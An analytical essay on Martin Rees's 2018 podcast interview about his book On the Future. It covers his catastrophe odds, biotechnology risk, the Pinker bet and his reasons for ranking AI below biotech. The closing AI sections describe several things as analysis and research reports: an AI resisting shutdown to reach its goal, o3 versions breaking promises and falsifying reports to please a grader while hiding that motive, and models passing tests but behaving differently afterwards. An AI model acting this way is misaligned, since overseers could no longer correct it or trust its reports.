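# Martin Rees on his book On the Future: the 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast interview

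## The interview, the book and the odds of surviving the century

*Martin Rees on the Prospects for Humanity* is a 53-minute podcast interview with the British cosmologist Martin Rees about his book *On the Future: Prospects for Humanity*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released it on 11 October 2018, five days before the book came out. Rees spoke about climate change, population, biotechnology, artificial intelligence, Mars and freezing the dead.

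Ariel Conn, the interviewer, belonged to FLI's core team and produced its monthly podcast on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Most recent episodes had dealt with AI, and Conn presented this one as a return to the wider field. Kumar (2019), in *FLI December, 2018 Newsletter*, named it one of the year's two most popular episodes. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), the institute's two podcast series drew 83,000 listens that year, nearly triple their 2017 reach.

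Rees, born in York in 1942, became known for his work on black holes, quasars and the formation of galaxies. He was president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010 and joined the House of Lords in 2005. He held the honorary title of Astronomer Royal from 1995 until he retired from it in 2025, when the British government announced Michele Dougherty as his successor (*Astronomer Royal*, 2025).

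His public work on catastrophe goes back to his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the programmer Jaan Tallinn. In a June 2017 interview with Vision, *X-Risks and Human Destiny*, Rees gave two reasons for starting such a centre: the main threats now come from human action rather than asteroids or earthquakes, and the world is so interconnected that a disaster in one large region would probably hurt all the others.

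Rees had ties to his hosts. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Baron Martin Rees*, a short biography, mentions his seat on FLI's Scientific Advisory Board. Tallinn, his co-founder at CSER, sits on FLI's board of directors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our people*, and gave money to FLI in 2018. Conn listed Rees's academies and other boards when introducing him but left out his seat on FLI's advisory board, though Rees remarked near the end that he felt privileged to be part of such groups. The conversation is accordingly friendly. Conn sometimes disagreed (doubting, for instance, that people would act in time even against an asteroid) but never asked Rees where a number came from.

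Princeton University Press summarizes *On the Future* as a plea to think rationally, globally, collectively and optimistically about the long term. Reviewers mostly liked it. Kirkus Reviews, an American trade journal, recommended it to everyone who cares about the Earth's future. But the New Statesman's reviewer found Rees "strangely enervated" about the prospect of superintelligent machines replacing humanity, and too ready to treat human obsolescence as good news.

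That is a fair description of his tone. But in Undark's *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future*, an email interview about the same book, Rees wrote that people should welcome a future run by machines only if the machines were conscious, and that it would seem bleak otherwise.

### Technical optimist, political pessimist

Conn had expected a gloomier book, and asked what message readers should take from it. Rees replied that he was "a technical optimist, but political pessimist", a label he had used with Vision the year before. He is optimistic about technology because he sees that 7.5 billion people could not live as well as they do without the technology of the past hundred years, and that better technology is on its way.

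Rees's pessimism comes from what he called the very big gap between the way the world could be and the way it is. He thinks humanity has the means to give everyone a decent life and that the obstacle is political. The poorest billion live miserably, though the wealth of the thousand richest people could do a lot to relieve them.

He put the point more sharply to Undark when its interviewer raised the work of Steven Pinker, a psychologist with whom Rees also has a bet about biotechnology. Rees accepts Pinker's figures showing long gains in health, life expectancy and literacy, but he rejects the inference that today's institutions are ethically better than those of the past. He argued that medieval rulers could have done little about their people's wretched lives, whereas modern societies could do a great deal and don't. The gap between what could be done and what is done is therefore, in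 his view, wider than ever.

The gap between the best achievable level of welfare and the actual level can grow even as people become far better off. If the best achievable level rises from 10 to 100 on some scale while the actual level rises from 9 to 60, the gap grows from 1 to 40. Rees can still say that institutions are wasting more than they used to, and that seems defensible as a moral judgement. But a growing gap is no reason to expect things to get worse, which is what most people mean by pessimism.

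Rees argues separately that new technologies, especially in biology and computing, let a small group or even one person cause worldwide harm, by mistake or on purpose. He thinks societies have grown complacent because no such disaster has happened yet. His best-known number can be read in different ways, which affects how likely he seems to think such a disaster is and how bad it would be.

### What the 50/50 refers to

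Conn said Rees had written of "essentially a 50/50 chance of some sort of existential risk". Rees answered the rest of the question without addressing the number, which he should probably have corrected.

The figure comes from the prologue of *Our Final Century*, where Rees put the odds at "no better than fifty-fifty" that "our present civilisation on Earth" will last to the end of the century. Tickell (2003) quoted the sentence in a sceptical review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. A few lines later in the book, Rees wrote that technology "could" end humanity's whole future, but he gave no odds for that.

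His later explanations agree with this. In Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, an interview about the 2003 book, he said he was not predicting the end of the world. He meant a 50 percent chance of a setback to civilisation as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. His estimate therefore refers to a global disaster that would wreck societies but leave survivors who might recover.

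Summaries of Rees's estimate still differ. Illing (2018) correctly wrote in *Vox interviews Martin Rees* that Rees "gave civilization a 50-50 chance", although the headline on Vox changed "civilization" to "humanity". The Economist reported in January 2019 that he had put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at around 50%. Rees's own centre, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reposted that sentence without a correction in *Will humans wipe out humanity?* (2019). The philosopher A. C. Grayling combined both readings in *Apocalypse Now*, putting humankind's odds of lasting until 2100 at roughly even, then adding "at least without one or more major catastrophes".

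The publishers are partly to blame. Rees had called the book *Our Final Century?*, and he recalled in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Martin Rees comments in the New Statesman* that his British publisher deleted the question mark and the American one changed "Century" to "Hour". The British edition that Tickell reviewed also had the subtitle *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, so anyone who read only the cover got the wrong idea of his claim.

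A harder problem is that the size of the setback has changed over the years while the odds have stayed the same. In 2003 Rees said present civilisation might not survive. Later he compared the setback to nuclear war. In June 2017 he told Vision there was "at least a 50 percent risk" of a very severe setback, but conceded that nobody can really calculate it. In August 2018, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Sunday Times interview Martin Rees*, he thought humanity would be lucky to escape at least some catastrophic setbacks, "social disruptions and so on".

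Rees wrote to Undark that it was "most unlikely that our species would be wiped out" but that people would be lucky to avoid major setbacks. The Economist found the 2018 book "more sanguine" than its predecessor. His view on extinction, at least, seems not to have changed. But he now counts much less severe events as disasters, which makes an even chance of disaster a much less startling forecast.

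### Testing the number

The years since 2003 are only weak evidence about whether Rees was right. The following calculation is not his. If the yearly risk *p* is constant and the chance of getting through the 97 years from 2003 to 2100 is one half, then (1 − *p*)^97 = 0.5, which gives *p* of about 0.7%. So even if Rees was exactly right, the chance of reaching 2026 unharmed was 0.993^23, or about 85%.

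A 2003 estimate that put the risk for the whole period at 10% would imply about a 97.5% chance of getting through the first 23 years without a catastrophe. A reader who at first thought this estimate and Rees's equally likely to be right should now give Rees's a probability of about 47%.

Even this small shift is probably too large, because it assumes a constant yearly risk, while Rees expects the danger to grow as the technology spreads. If the yearly risk starts at zero in 2003 and rises in a straight line, with the odds of surviving to 2100 still even, the chance of reaching 2026 safely is about 96%, so the years without a catastrophe are only very weak evidence against his estimate.

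All of this assumes that the years were quiet, but the Covid-19 pandemic killed millions of people and shut down much of the world economy. The pandemic arguably fulfilled Rees's forecast if "social disruptions" are enough, but not if the disaster has to be on the scale of a nuclear war. He has not defined the forecast precisely enough to settle which standard applies.

Tickell doubted the prediction for a different reason. People have predicted the end throughout recorded history without it coming, and he had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense". Those failed predictions would be weak evidence against a prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to notice a correct one, but they are stronger evidence against a prediction of a setback, which survivors would remember. However, the technologies that worry Rees are newer than nearly all of that record.

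The record also includes the Cold War. Rees noted in *Our Final Century* that some people thought the total risk of nuclear Armageddon in those years was as high as fifty percent, which would mean the world survived partly by luck. Spread over four decades, that risk is about 1.7% a year, more than twice the rate his own figure implies for this century.

Other forecasters have defined their events more tightly. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, reports on a 2022 tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. Participants gave separate forecasts for extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000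 people left alive, and for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation fails to survive | To 2100 | At least 50% |
| Ord, 2020 | Extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential | Next 100 years | About 17% |
| Specialists, 2022 (median) | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | To 2100 | 20% |
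| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | To 2100 | 9% |
| Specialists, 2022 (median) | Extinction | To 2100 | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction | To 2100 | 1% |

Rees's 50% refers to a different event from the 1% and the 6%. The closest match is a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, for which his figure is two and a half times the specialists' estimate and more than five times the superforecasters'. If he means something as bad as a full nuclear war, which could kill far more than a tenth, they disagree even more than these ratios suggest.

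None of these figures is based on an observed frequency, and the tournament's may be out of date because its participants answered before the release of ChatGPT. But the tournament gave its participants a fixed question and had them debate it with one another, while Rees's number is one well-informed person's judgement. The comparison suggests that his estimate is among the more pessimistic.

### One part in 10,000

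Near the end of the interview, Rees argued that centres like CSER and FLI more than justify their existence if their work reduces the chance of a disaster by one part in 10,000. He had founded or advised these organisations, so his calculation is worth checking.

If a disaster would kill everybody, lowering its probability by 0.0001 would save 750,000 lives in expectation, based on the 7.5 billion people alive in 2018. The Future of Life Institute spent $3 million that year, most of it on research grants to ten teams working on the safety of advanced AI. If one year of such spending achieved the whole reduction, it would cost $4 per expected life saved.

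The result depends heavily on what "one part in 10,000" means. It could equally mean that the risk shrinks by a ten-thousandth of itself. If the risk of extinction is 1%, that is a drop of one in a million, or 7,500 lives saved at $400 each. Rees thinks extinction very unlikely, so he may well have had a smaller disaster in mind. If that disaster killed a tenth of humanity, the first figure would fall to 75,000 lives.

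On any of these readings the price is low. If a donor could save a life elsewhere for $5,000, spending $3 million would have to save only 600 people to compete. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in 12.5 million would save that many in expectation. Rees asked for a reduction over a thousand times larger than this.

The word "really" is the weak point of his sentence, because nobody could observe a change this small. Telling a 50% risk from a 49.99% risk by experience would take hundreds of millions of centuries. A group that studies catastrophes might also raise the risk, by drawing attention to a method that a malicious reader would otherwise have missed. A rise of one part in 10,000 would lose the same 750,000 lives that an equal reduction would save.

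Another worry is that this calculation could seem to justify almost any project, including foolish ones, because even a tiny probability can give a large number when multiplied by the world's population. Rees knows this style of reasoning well. He called a chapter of *Our Final Century* "A Pascalian Wager", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should settle how one lives.

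Rees also gave Conn a second, better argument. He pointed out that huge numbers of people work on small risks such as carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation, so it is hardly disproportionate for a few groups to study improbable threats to everyone. This argument doesn't depend on an estimate of lives saved, but it does require some reason to think those groups can find out something useful. The fair way to judge that is by their work on particular threats.

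## Biotechnology, small groups and a fragile society

Rees spoke most firmly about the dangers of biotechnology, saying in the Future of Life Institute interview that people should worry far more about it than about AI. He did not object to most of the technology, and called the gene-editing tool CRISPR very benign when doctors use it to remove a single damaging gene. He was more uneasy about gene drives, which spread an inherited change through a wild species. A gene drive could wipe out a mosquito species that carries a deadly virus, but losing the species might upset the ecology in unforeseen ways.

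He worried more about the escape or misuse of altered pathogens. His example was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 teams in Wisconsin and the Netherlands did this with a bird flu virus. Supporters said the work would help the world prepare vaccines before nature produced something similar. Critics thought the benefit was too speculative to justify the risk of a leak or theft.

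### "Someone somewhere"

Rees's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The dangerous techniques need only small, widely available equipment.
2. No authority can enforce rules about them worldwide.
3. So someone, somewhere, will do whatever can be done.
4. The world is so interconnected that the harm will spread everywhere.

Rees (2021) noted in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an essay he wrote with Pinker, that building a nuclear weapon takes elaborate, conspicuous, special-purpose facilities, whereas biotechnology uses small-scale equipment that also has innocent uses. Hobbyists practise it, and many hundreds of laboratories study or modify dangerous pathogens.

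But people with access to the equipment may still lack the ability to cause a catastrophe. In his first public prediction on the subject, in 2002, Rees expected that thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe by 2020. Millions looks much too high. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* rates lone attacks with a dangerous virus as very unlikely for now because of technical barriers, though future AI systems might lower them.

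To support his claim about enforcement, Rees compared the present with 1975, when leading molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. They agreed on guidelines about which experiments nobody should do. Scientists have since held many similar meetings, but Rees doubts that these can work as well, because the field has grown from a few academics in North America and Europe to researchers around the world who are under commercial pressure, and "bio-hacking is almost a student recreation". He thinks enforcing global rules will be as hopeless as enforcing drug or tax laws.

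US policy gives Rees some support. The government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017, and suspended funding for the most dangerous work again in 2025. Such rules apply only to people who accept government funding.

The comparison with drug laws is weaker than it looks, however. Drug laws fail largely because millions of customers will pay, so a new dealer soon replaces each one the police arrest, but hardly anyone would pay for a plague. Tax laws work fairly well in many countries, where most people pay most of what they owe. Rules that stopped nine out of ten dangerous experiments would presumably remove much of the risk, although perhaps less than nine-tenths of it, because the people who ignored them would tend to be the most reckless.

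Rees could accept all of this and still worry. He argues that partial success is enough for drugs and taxes, but not for a pathogen that could spread around the world from a single release.

Conn asked whether Rees expected such a release to come from an accident or from malice, and he said it could be either. In 2007, for example, foot-and-mouth disease accidentally escaped from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey and caused a serious outbreak among British livestock.

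Rees thinks governments and terrorists with well-defined aims hold back from using biological weapons because nobody can predict how a disease will spread or whom it will kill. He overstated this when he told Conn that governments don't use such weapons, since Japan's army spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War. Unpredictability is still a good reason to hold back, but it wouldn't deter the person Rees called his worst nightmare, someone who thinks there are too many humans on the planet and has the mindset of an extreme animal-rights activist, because that person's purpose would be to kill indiscriminately.

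### How many would try, and how many would succeed

Pinker's objections are mostly statistical. He argued that an extreme and specific kind of event is unlikely if it has never happened before. The successful bioterror attacks he could find were very small by comparison. The Rajneeshee cult made 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984 but killed no one, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. A Soviet anthrax leak killed 66.

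He also thinks that very few people want senseless destruction, since otherwise every city would have bombings and mass shootings daily. Fewer still have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. Lone geniuses seldom achieve great technical feats, and plotters who recruit help become more exposed to incompetence, defection and surveillance. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a good example supporting Pinker's argument. It had money and trained scientists and wanted to cause mass death, but its attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s killed no one.

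His claim about precedent now looks weaker, at least for accidents. In 1977 an H1N1 flu virus that had vanished two decades earlier reappeared and spread around the world, killing about 700,000 people by a commonly cited estimate. UC San Diego researchers reported in 2026 that its genes carry signs of growth in a laboratory, which supports an old suspicion that it came from a research accident. Zimmer (2026) quoted an outside scientist who found this "very cool" but warned that samples capture only a fraction of a virus's evolution. If the suspicion is right, an accident on nearly the scale Rees feared happened decades before CRISPR.

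Rees replied to Pinker by comparing pandemics to finance, where one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains. He argued that rare but extreme pandemics account for most of the total risk, so a long period without one is little reassurance. Pinker agrees that wars and pandemics have a "thick tail", meaning that the worst events are unlikely but not astronomically unlikely.

Some invented numbers show where they still differ. Suppose a million people could cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of trying each year. That makes one attempt per decade on average. If every attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^(10⁷), or about 63%. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the chance is about 1%.

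Nobody has measured how many people are capable of such an attack or how often they would succeed, so a reasonable person could hold either view. Rees's point about extremes matters even at the lower figure. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, a 1% chance per decade means an expected loss of a million lives per decade, far more than were lost in all the attacks on Pinker's list. So an attack could be as unlikely as Pinker thinks and still deserve a great deal of attention, as Rees argues.

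However, this reply does not show that someone will do whatever can be done. At 1% per decade, the chance of a catastrophe would take almost seven centuries to reach one half. The "someone somewhere" claim is a forecast only if many people are capable, or their number keeps growing, and if many of their attempts would work.

### The bet

Rees had offered to bet on his forecast through Long Bets, a website for wagers about the long-term future. He predicted that one instance of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before 2021. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Casualties included people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead. Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400, with the winnings going to charity. Rees said he fervently hoped to lose.

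Covid-19 later caused well over a million casualties. Rees and Pinker agreed that a natural pandemic would not count and that a laboratory origin would make Rees the winner. When the bet fell due in the first week of January 2021, most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to humans, so Pinker could have claimed victory. But the two agreed at once, by email, to wait for clearer evidence, because they could not rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a laboratory in the city where doctors recorded the first cases.

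In June 2021 Rees and Pinker conceded that their bet might never be settled. *Betting men* (Pinker, 2024) explains that the following year, to end it, they adopted the criterion and deadline of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that Covid-19 more likely than not began in a laboratory.

The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, went through the list in the Spectator on 7 December 2024 and, like Pinker himself, expected Pinker to win. Ridley attributed the silence of most national agencies to bureaucratic inertia, saw no chance that China's agency would blame a Chinese laboratory, and pointed out that Public Health England no longer existed.

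However, Rees told Ridley that the "odds have tilted in favour of the lab-origin of the virus", and Pinker, though uncertain, put the probability of a leak at 0.6. Pinker was therefore likely to win even though he thought he had probably been wrong about the event itself. Rees also told Ridley that he hoped nobody would ever find out what happened in Wuhan, because identifying a villain would worsen relations between the United States and China.

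The deadline passed without the two statements. Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved as "No" on 2 January 2025, so Pinker wins under the agreed rule.

The result is almost no evidence about where the virus came from, because the agencies would probably have kept quiet either way. Suppose there was a 5% chance that two of them would speak up if the virus had leaked, and no chance if it hadn't. Someone who began with Pinker's 60% should then lower it only to about 59%. Pinker made the same point when he said that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, while a scientific opinion should take in all the relevant evidence.

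### The origin of Covid-19

Virologists who study how pandemics begin mostly favour an animal origin for COVID-19. WHO (2025) reported that its panel of 27 experts, after more than three years of work, thought the available evidence weighed towards a jump from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two 2022 studies that found the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market. But the panel left every hypothesis open. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and China has not given the panel the early genetic sequences and laboratory records that WHO requested.

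The laboratory theory has more support among American officials. Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA had come to favour it, with low confidence and without new evidence, a few weeks after the bet's deadline. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, asserted outright that there had been a leak, in ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, disputed that the released documents support this. Turley (2026) writes in *This is Going to Surprise Some People* that Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden White House's Covid response, now also thinks a leak is the most likely explanation.

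Ridley's strongest evidence is that, the year before the outbreak, scientists at the Wuhan institute were party to a proposal to give bat viruses of this family an unusual feature that the Covid virus turned out to have. But the UC San Diego researchers who found laboratory traces in the 1977 flu found none when they examined the Covid virus. That counts against long manipulation in a laboratory, but less against the escape of a virus collected in the wild.

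Even proof of a leak would support only part of Rees's argument, that bioerror can kill millions. The Wuhan institute is a large state laboratory where a government could enforce safety rules, so a leak there would provide little evidence for his concerns about hobbyists, lone fanatics or laws that nobody can enforce.

### High expectations

When Conn asked which threats people underrate, Rees said, among other things, that modern societies are brittle because their members expect so much. He gave the example of a natural pandemic. When the Black Death killed nearly half the people in some medieval towns, the rest "went on fatalistically". But if a plague affected even 1% of Americans, he said, there would be "complete social breakdown", because hospitals would overflow and people would feel cheated of treatment they knew existed.

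Events in the United States tested this forecast less than two years later. One percent of Americans is about 3.3 million people, and the interpretation of the forecast depends on what "affected" means.

| Meaning of "affected" | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|
| Infected | Confirmed cases passed 1% of the population in July 2020, and most Americans later caught the virus |
| In hospital | About six million admissions by spring 2023, nearly 2% of the population, but never more than about 160,000 patients at once |
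| Killed | More than 1.2 million deaths, about 0.4% of the population, over several years |

If Rees meant infections, he was clearly wrong. He was probably also wrong if he meant patients who needed a hospital bed, which fits his reasoning best. But those patients came in waves over three years, and a disease that sent 3.3 million people to hospital in one month would be a much harsher test. His claim remains untested only if he meant a plague that killed 1% of the population.

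The mechanism he described did operate in some places. Idaho allowed its hospitals to ration care in September 2021, when they had more patients than they could treat properly. People were angry about many things in those years, including masks, school closures and vaccines, and murders rose by nearly 30% in 2020. But the country stayed far from complete breakdown. Shops still had food, the power stayed on and a national election took place.

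Rees seems to have underestimated how much the technology that raises people's expectations also helps a society cope. During the Covid-19 pandemic, millions of people could work from home, and companies produced vaccines within a year. He also overstated how quietly medieval people accepted the plague. In Strasbourg in 1349, a mob burned hundreds of Jews, whom it blamed for the disease.

### Robots and the export route

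Rees thought inequality between countries was the other underrated threat. South Korea, Taiwan and the other "Asian tigers" grew rich by making goods more cheaply than Western workers could. Rees argued that robots now allow rich countries to bring this work home, so Africa and the Middle East will not have the same chance. People there have mobile phones and know what they are missing, and he expected bitterness, mass migration and conflict. He wanted wealthy nations to subsidise development in poorer ones, partly out of self-interest.

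The evidence on robots is mixed. Marius Faber's *Robots and Reshoring* (2020) found that robots in the United States reduced employment in the parts of Mexico most exposed to them, which is the effect Rees described. But *Robots, Tasks and Trade* (2018), by Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers, found that industries in rich countries that adopted more robots bought more from poorer countries. Robots lower costs, so factories produce more and need more parts and materials from abroad.

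One much-publicised attempt to bring manufacturing work home failed soon after the interview. The sportswear company Adidas had opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, but announced in 2019 that it would close both and use the technology at its suppliers in Asia. Some countries could evidently still grow by exporting, as Vietnam, which still had low wages, raised its yearly exports from about $240 billion in 2018 to more than $400 billion in 2024.

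Africa has mostly not taken the manufacturing route to development, and robots are probably not the main reason. Dani Rodrik showed in *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016) that countries which industrialised late have tended to reach peak factory employment at lower incomes than earlier ones did, a trend that began before industrial robots were common. Ethiopia built industrial parks for clothing exports, then lost its duty-free access to the American market in 2022 because of the war in Tigray. Better robots could still close the route, particularly in clothing, where machines have struggled to handle soft cloth. So far, Rees's worry that Africa will find it hard to catch up looks sounder than his view that robots are the reason.

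His remedy might also disappoint people who support it as a way to reduce migration. As poor countries grow richer, emigration usually rises until income reaches roughly $10,000 a head, because more people can afford to leave. Helping Africa close the gap would be worth doing for the sake of its people, but it could well increase migration to Europe for some decades.

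## Why Rees ranks AI below biotechnology

Rees explained only late in the interview why he worried so much less about AI than about biotechnology. He doubted the prospect of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. He had expressed similar priorities two weeks earlier in Carnegie Council's podcast *On the Future* (2018), where he named "bio and cyber" as his particular worry.

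Some well-known forecasts rank AI as a greater danger than biotechnology. In *The Precipice*, Ord gave a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals and one in thirty from an engineered pandemic, both over the next hundred years. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2%, against 0.8% for an engineered pathogen. Specialists in AI risk gave 12% for AI, and specialists in biological risk gave 3% for an engineered pathogen. Because different groups gave these two estimates, part of the gap may exist only because people who study AI risk are easier to alarm.

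### The argument from aggression

His case against takeover is short:

1. Biological evolution favoured intelligence, but it also favoured aggression.
2. It favoured aggression because living things had to struggle against one another to survive.
3. Machines will develop by "intelligent design", without that struggle.
4. So machines could become far more intelligent without becoming aggressive.

Rees claimed only that it is "not obvious" the two will go together. Pinker, his opponent in the bet, had made nearly the same argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). The argument is a good reply to anyone who expects intelligent machines to want power because intelligent apes do.

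But most researchers who worry about takeover don't expect that. They rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would have the same reasons to seek resources and avoid being stopped. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took special care, because it couldn't win games while off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

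Suppose a system's only goal is to get a report to a client by Friday. The chance of this is 95% if the system keeps running and 10% if its operators switch it off. Preventing the switch-off raises the chance of success by 85 percentage points, so the system will prevent it unless its goal also gives enough weight to obeying the operators. Largely the same reasoning applies if the goal is to cure malaria. The system can act this way without hostility, just as people have wiped out many species by clearing forests, usually without any ill will toward them.

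Rees could reply that this describes an idealised agent that plans far ahead, pursues a single goal and has the means to resist. Engineers might instead build systems that do a limited job and then stop. This hope is reasonable but depends on how much control engineers have over what they build.

### Design and selection

Selection partly shapes the behaviour of modern language models, which weakens Rees's contrast between design and evolution. Engineers do not write that behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

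The likeness can be stated exactly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that such training obeys the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average level of a trait changes between generations. For a trait that is visible in the model's output, it reduces to

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here *T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is how strongly an output shows it, and ω is the factor by which one step of training multiplies that output's probability. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and one step multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.2 and of all others by 0.8. Flattery rises from 50% to 60%, and the covariance is 0.1. This happens whether the grader rewarded flattery or something that tended to accompany it.

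To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with an answer suggested by another person. When these suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, it did not learn to follow them.

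This weakens Rees's argument less than it may seem to. The Price equation is an accounting rule that holds both for a breeder who selects gentle dogs and for wolves that fight over food. Whether training produces aggression depends on whether aggressive behaviour correlates with reward.

Evidence from a much larger model is more troubling. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model does what its developers intend or what it expects the grader to reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers needed cases where they differ. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained copies on thousands of made-up documents. In one set, OpenAI's leaders valued honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means. The other set reversed the two preferences.

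Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool in a coding task that it would fail if it kept the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify official reports, showed a similar pattern. The trend was weaker or uncertain on some other coding tasks, which measured only style. The results also cannot show how a version with safety training would behave.

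This tendency counts against the premise that machines develop by design, because the developers had not asked for it and it grew during training. Nobody would call it aggression, though. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Their test cannot distinguish this from seeking reward for its own sake.

A good reply on Rees's behalf is that selection can also make animals gentler. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and they became tame. An AI company could likewise penalise every sign of hostility or disobedience. But a model, unlike the foxes, might be able to work out what it is being tested for. It might then behave well in training and differently afterwards, and the company would be selecting for skill at passing the test.

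So the aggression argument removes only one bad reason to fear an AI takeover. Better reasons remain, so the argument gives little support to the words "far more" in Rees's ranking.

### Competent machines and unexplained decisions

Conn asked about AI that was extremely competent but mis-programmed, the result of "poor intelligent design". Rees replied that nobody should lose a credit rating or go to prison because of an algorithm that no one can explain to them.

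European law was already moving toward Rees's position. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect five months before the podcast, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind important automated decisions. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to a case much like Rees's example, in which a phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of how the system had used the data.

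However, a right to an explanation doesn't solve the problem Conn raised. If a hospital told a scheduling system to shorten its waiting list, the system might remove every patient who missed a phone call, and it could explain each removal perfectly. The problem is the goal, and explanations would help only if somebody read them in time and had the power to change the goal.

The explanation may also be incomplete. In Højmark and colleagues' tests of reward-seeking, the two o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but reasoned openly about the grader in only 30–32%, so at least some of those actions came with no visible sign of the motive.

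### Which comes first

Rees made a better point about AI when he praised Conn's colleagues for recognising that the order of events matters. A powerful computer under human control might help with other dangers, including the misuse of biotechnology, but people would not get that help if a computer went rogue first.

Suppose the chance of a biological catastrophe is 1% a year, and a reliable AI would cut it to 0.2%. Delaying that AI by ten years raises the chance of a catastrophe in the decade from about 2% to 9.6%. If a rogue AI would be equally bad, the delay is worthwhile only if it makes the AI at least 7.6 percentage points less likely to go rogue. If the pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity and the rogue AI would kill everyone, a reduction of 0.76 points would be enough, even before counting future generations.

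Rees's ranking therefore gives anyone who shares his fears about pathogens and his doubts about AI takeover a reason to want powerful AI soon, though he did not mention this. The more dangerous biotechnology is, the more harm could occur while we wait for an AI that could help.

The argument also assumes that the people who control the AI will use it well. An AI that obeys its operator would not be reassuring if that operator were the kind of fanatic Rees fears.

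### Two forecasts about speed

Rees expected AI takeover to be "rather slower than many of the evangelists suspect". Taken literally, the forecast has not been proved wrong, since no takeover has happened, but it has aged badly as a judgement about how fast AI would improve. Katja Grace and colleagues reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) that AI researchers, taken together, gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by about 2061. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the most evangelical forecasters, had long predicted human-level AI by 2029.

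Events so far look closer to Kurzweil's timetable. In November 2026 an AI research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. The system used a model made by Anthropic. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, wrote that it is rapidly becoming unremarkable for computers to "extend the bounds of human knowledge". Rees had foreseen that computers might one day solve physics problems that defeat every human mathematician, but he seems to have expected this to take longer.

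Rees also expected people to accept driverless cars in controlled environments and special motorway lanes, but said it was "not clear that we will ever" accept them on "an ordinary road in a traditional city." He thought the risk of hacking would hold them back.

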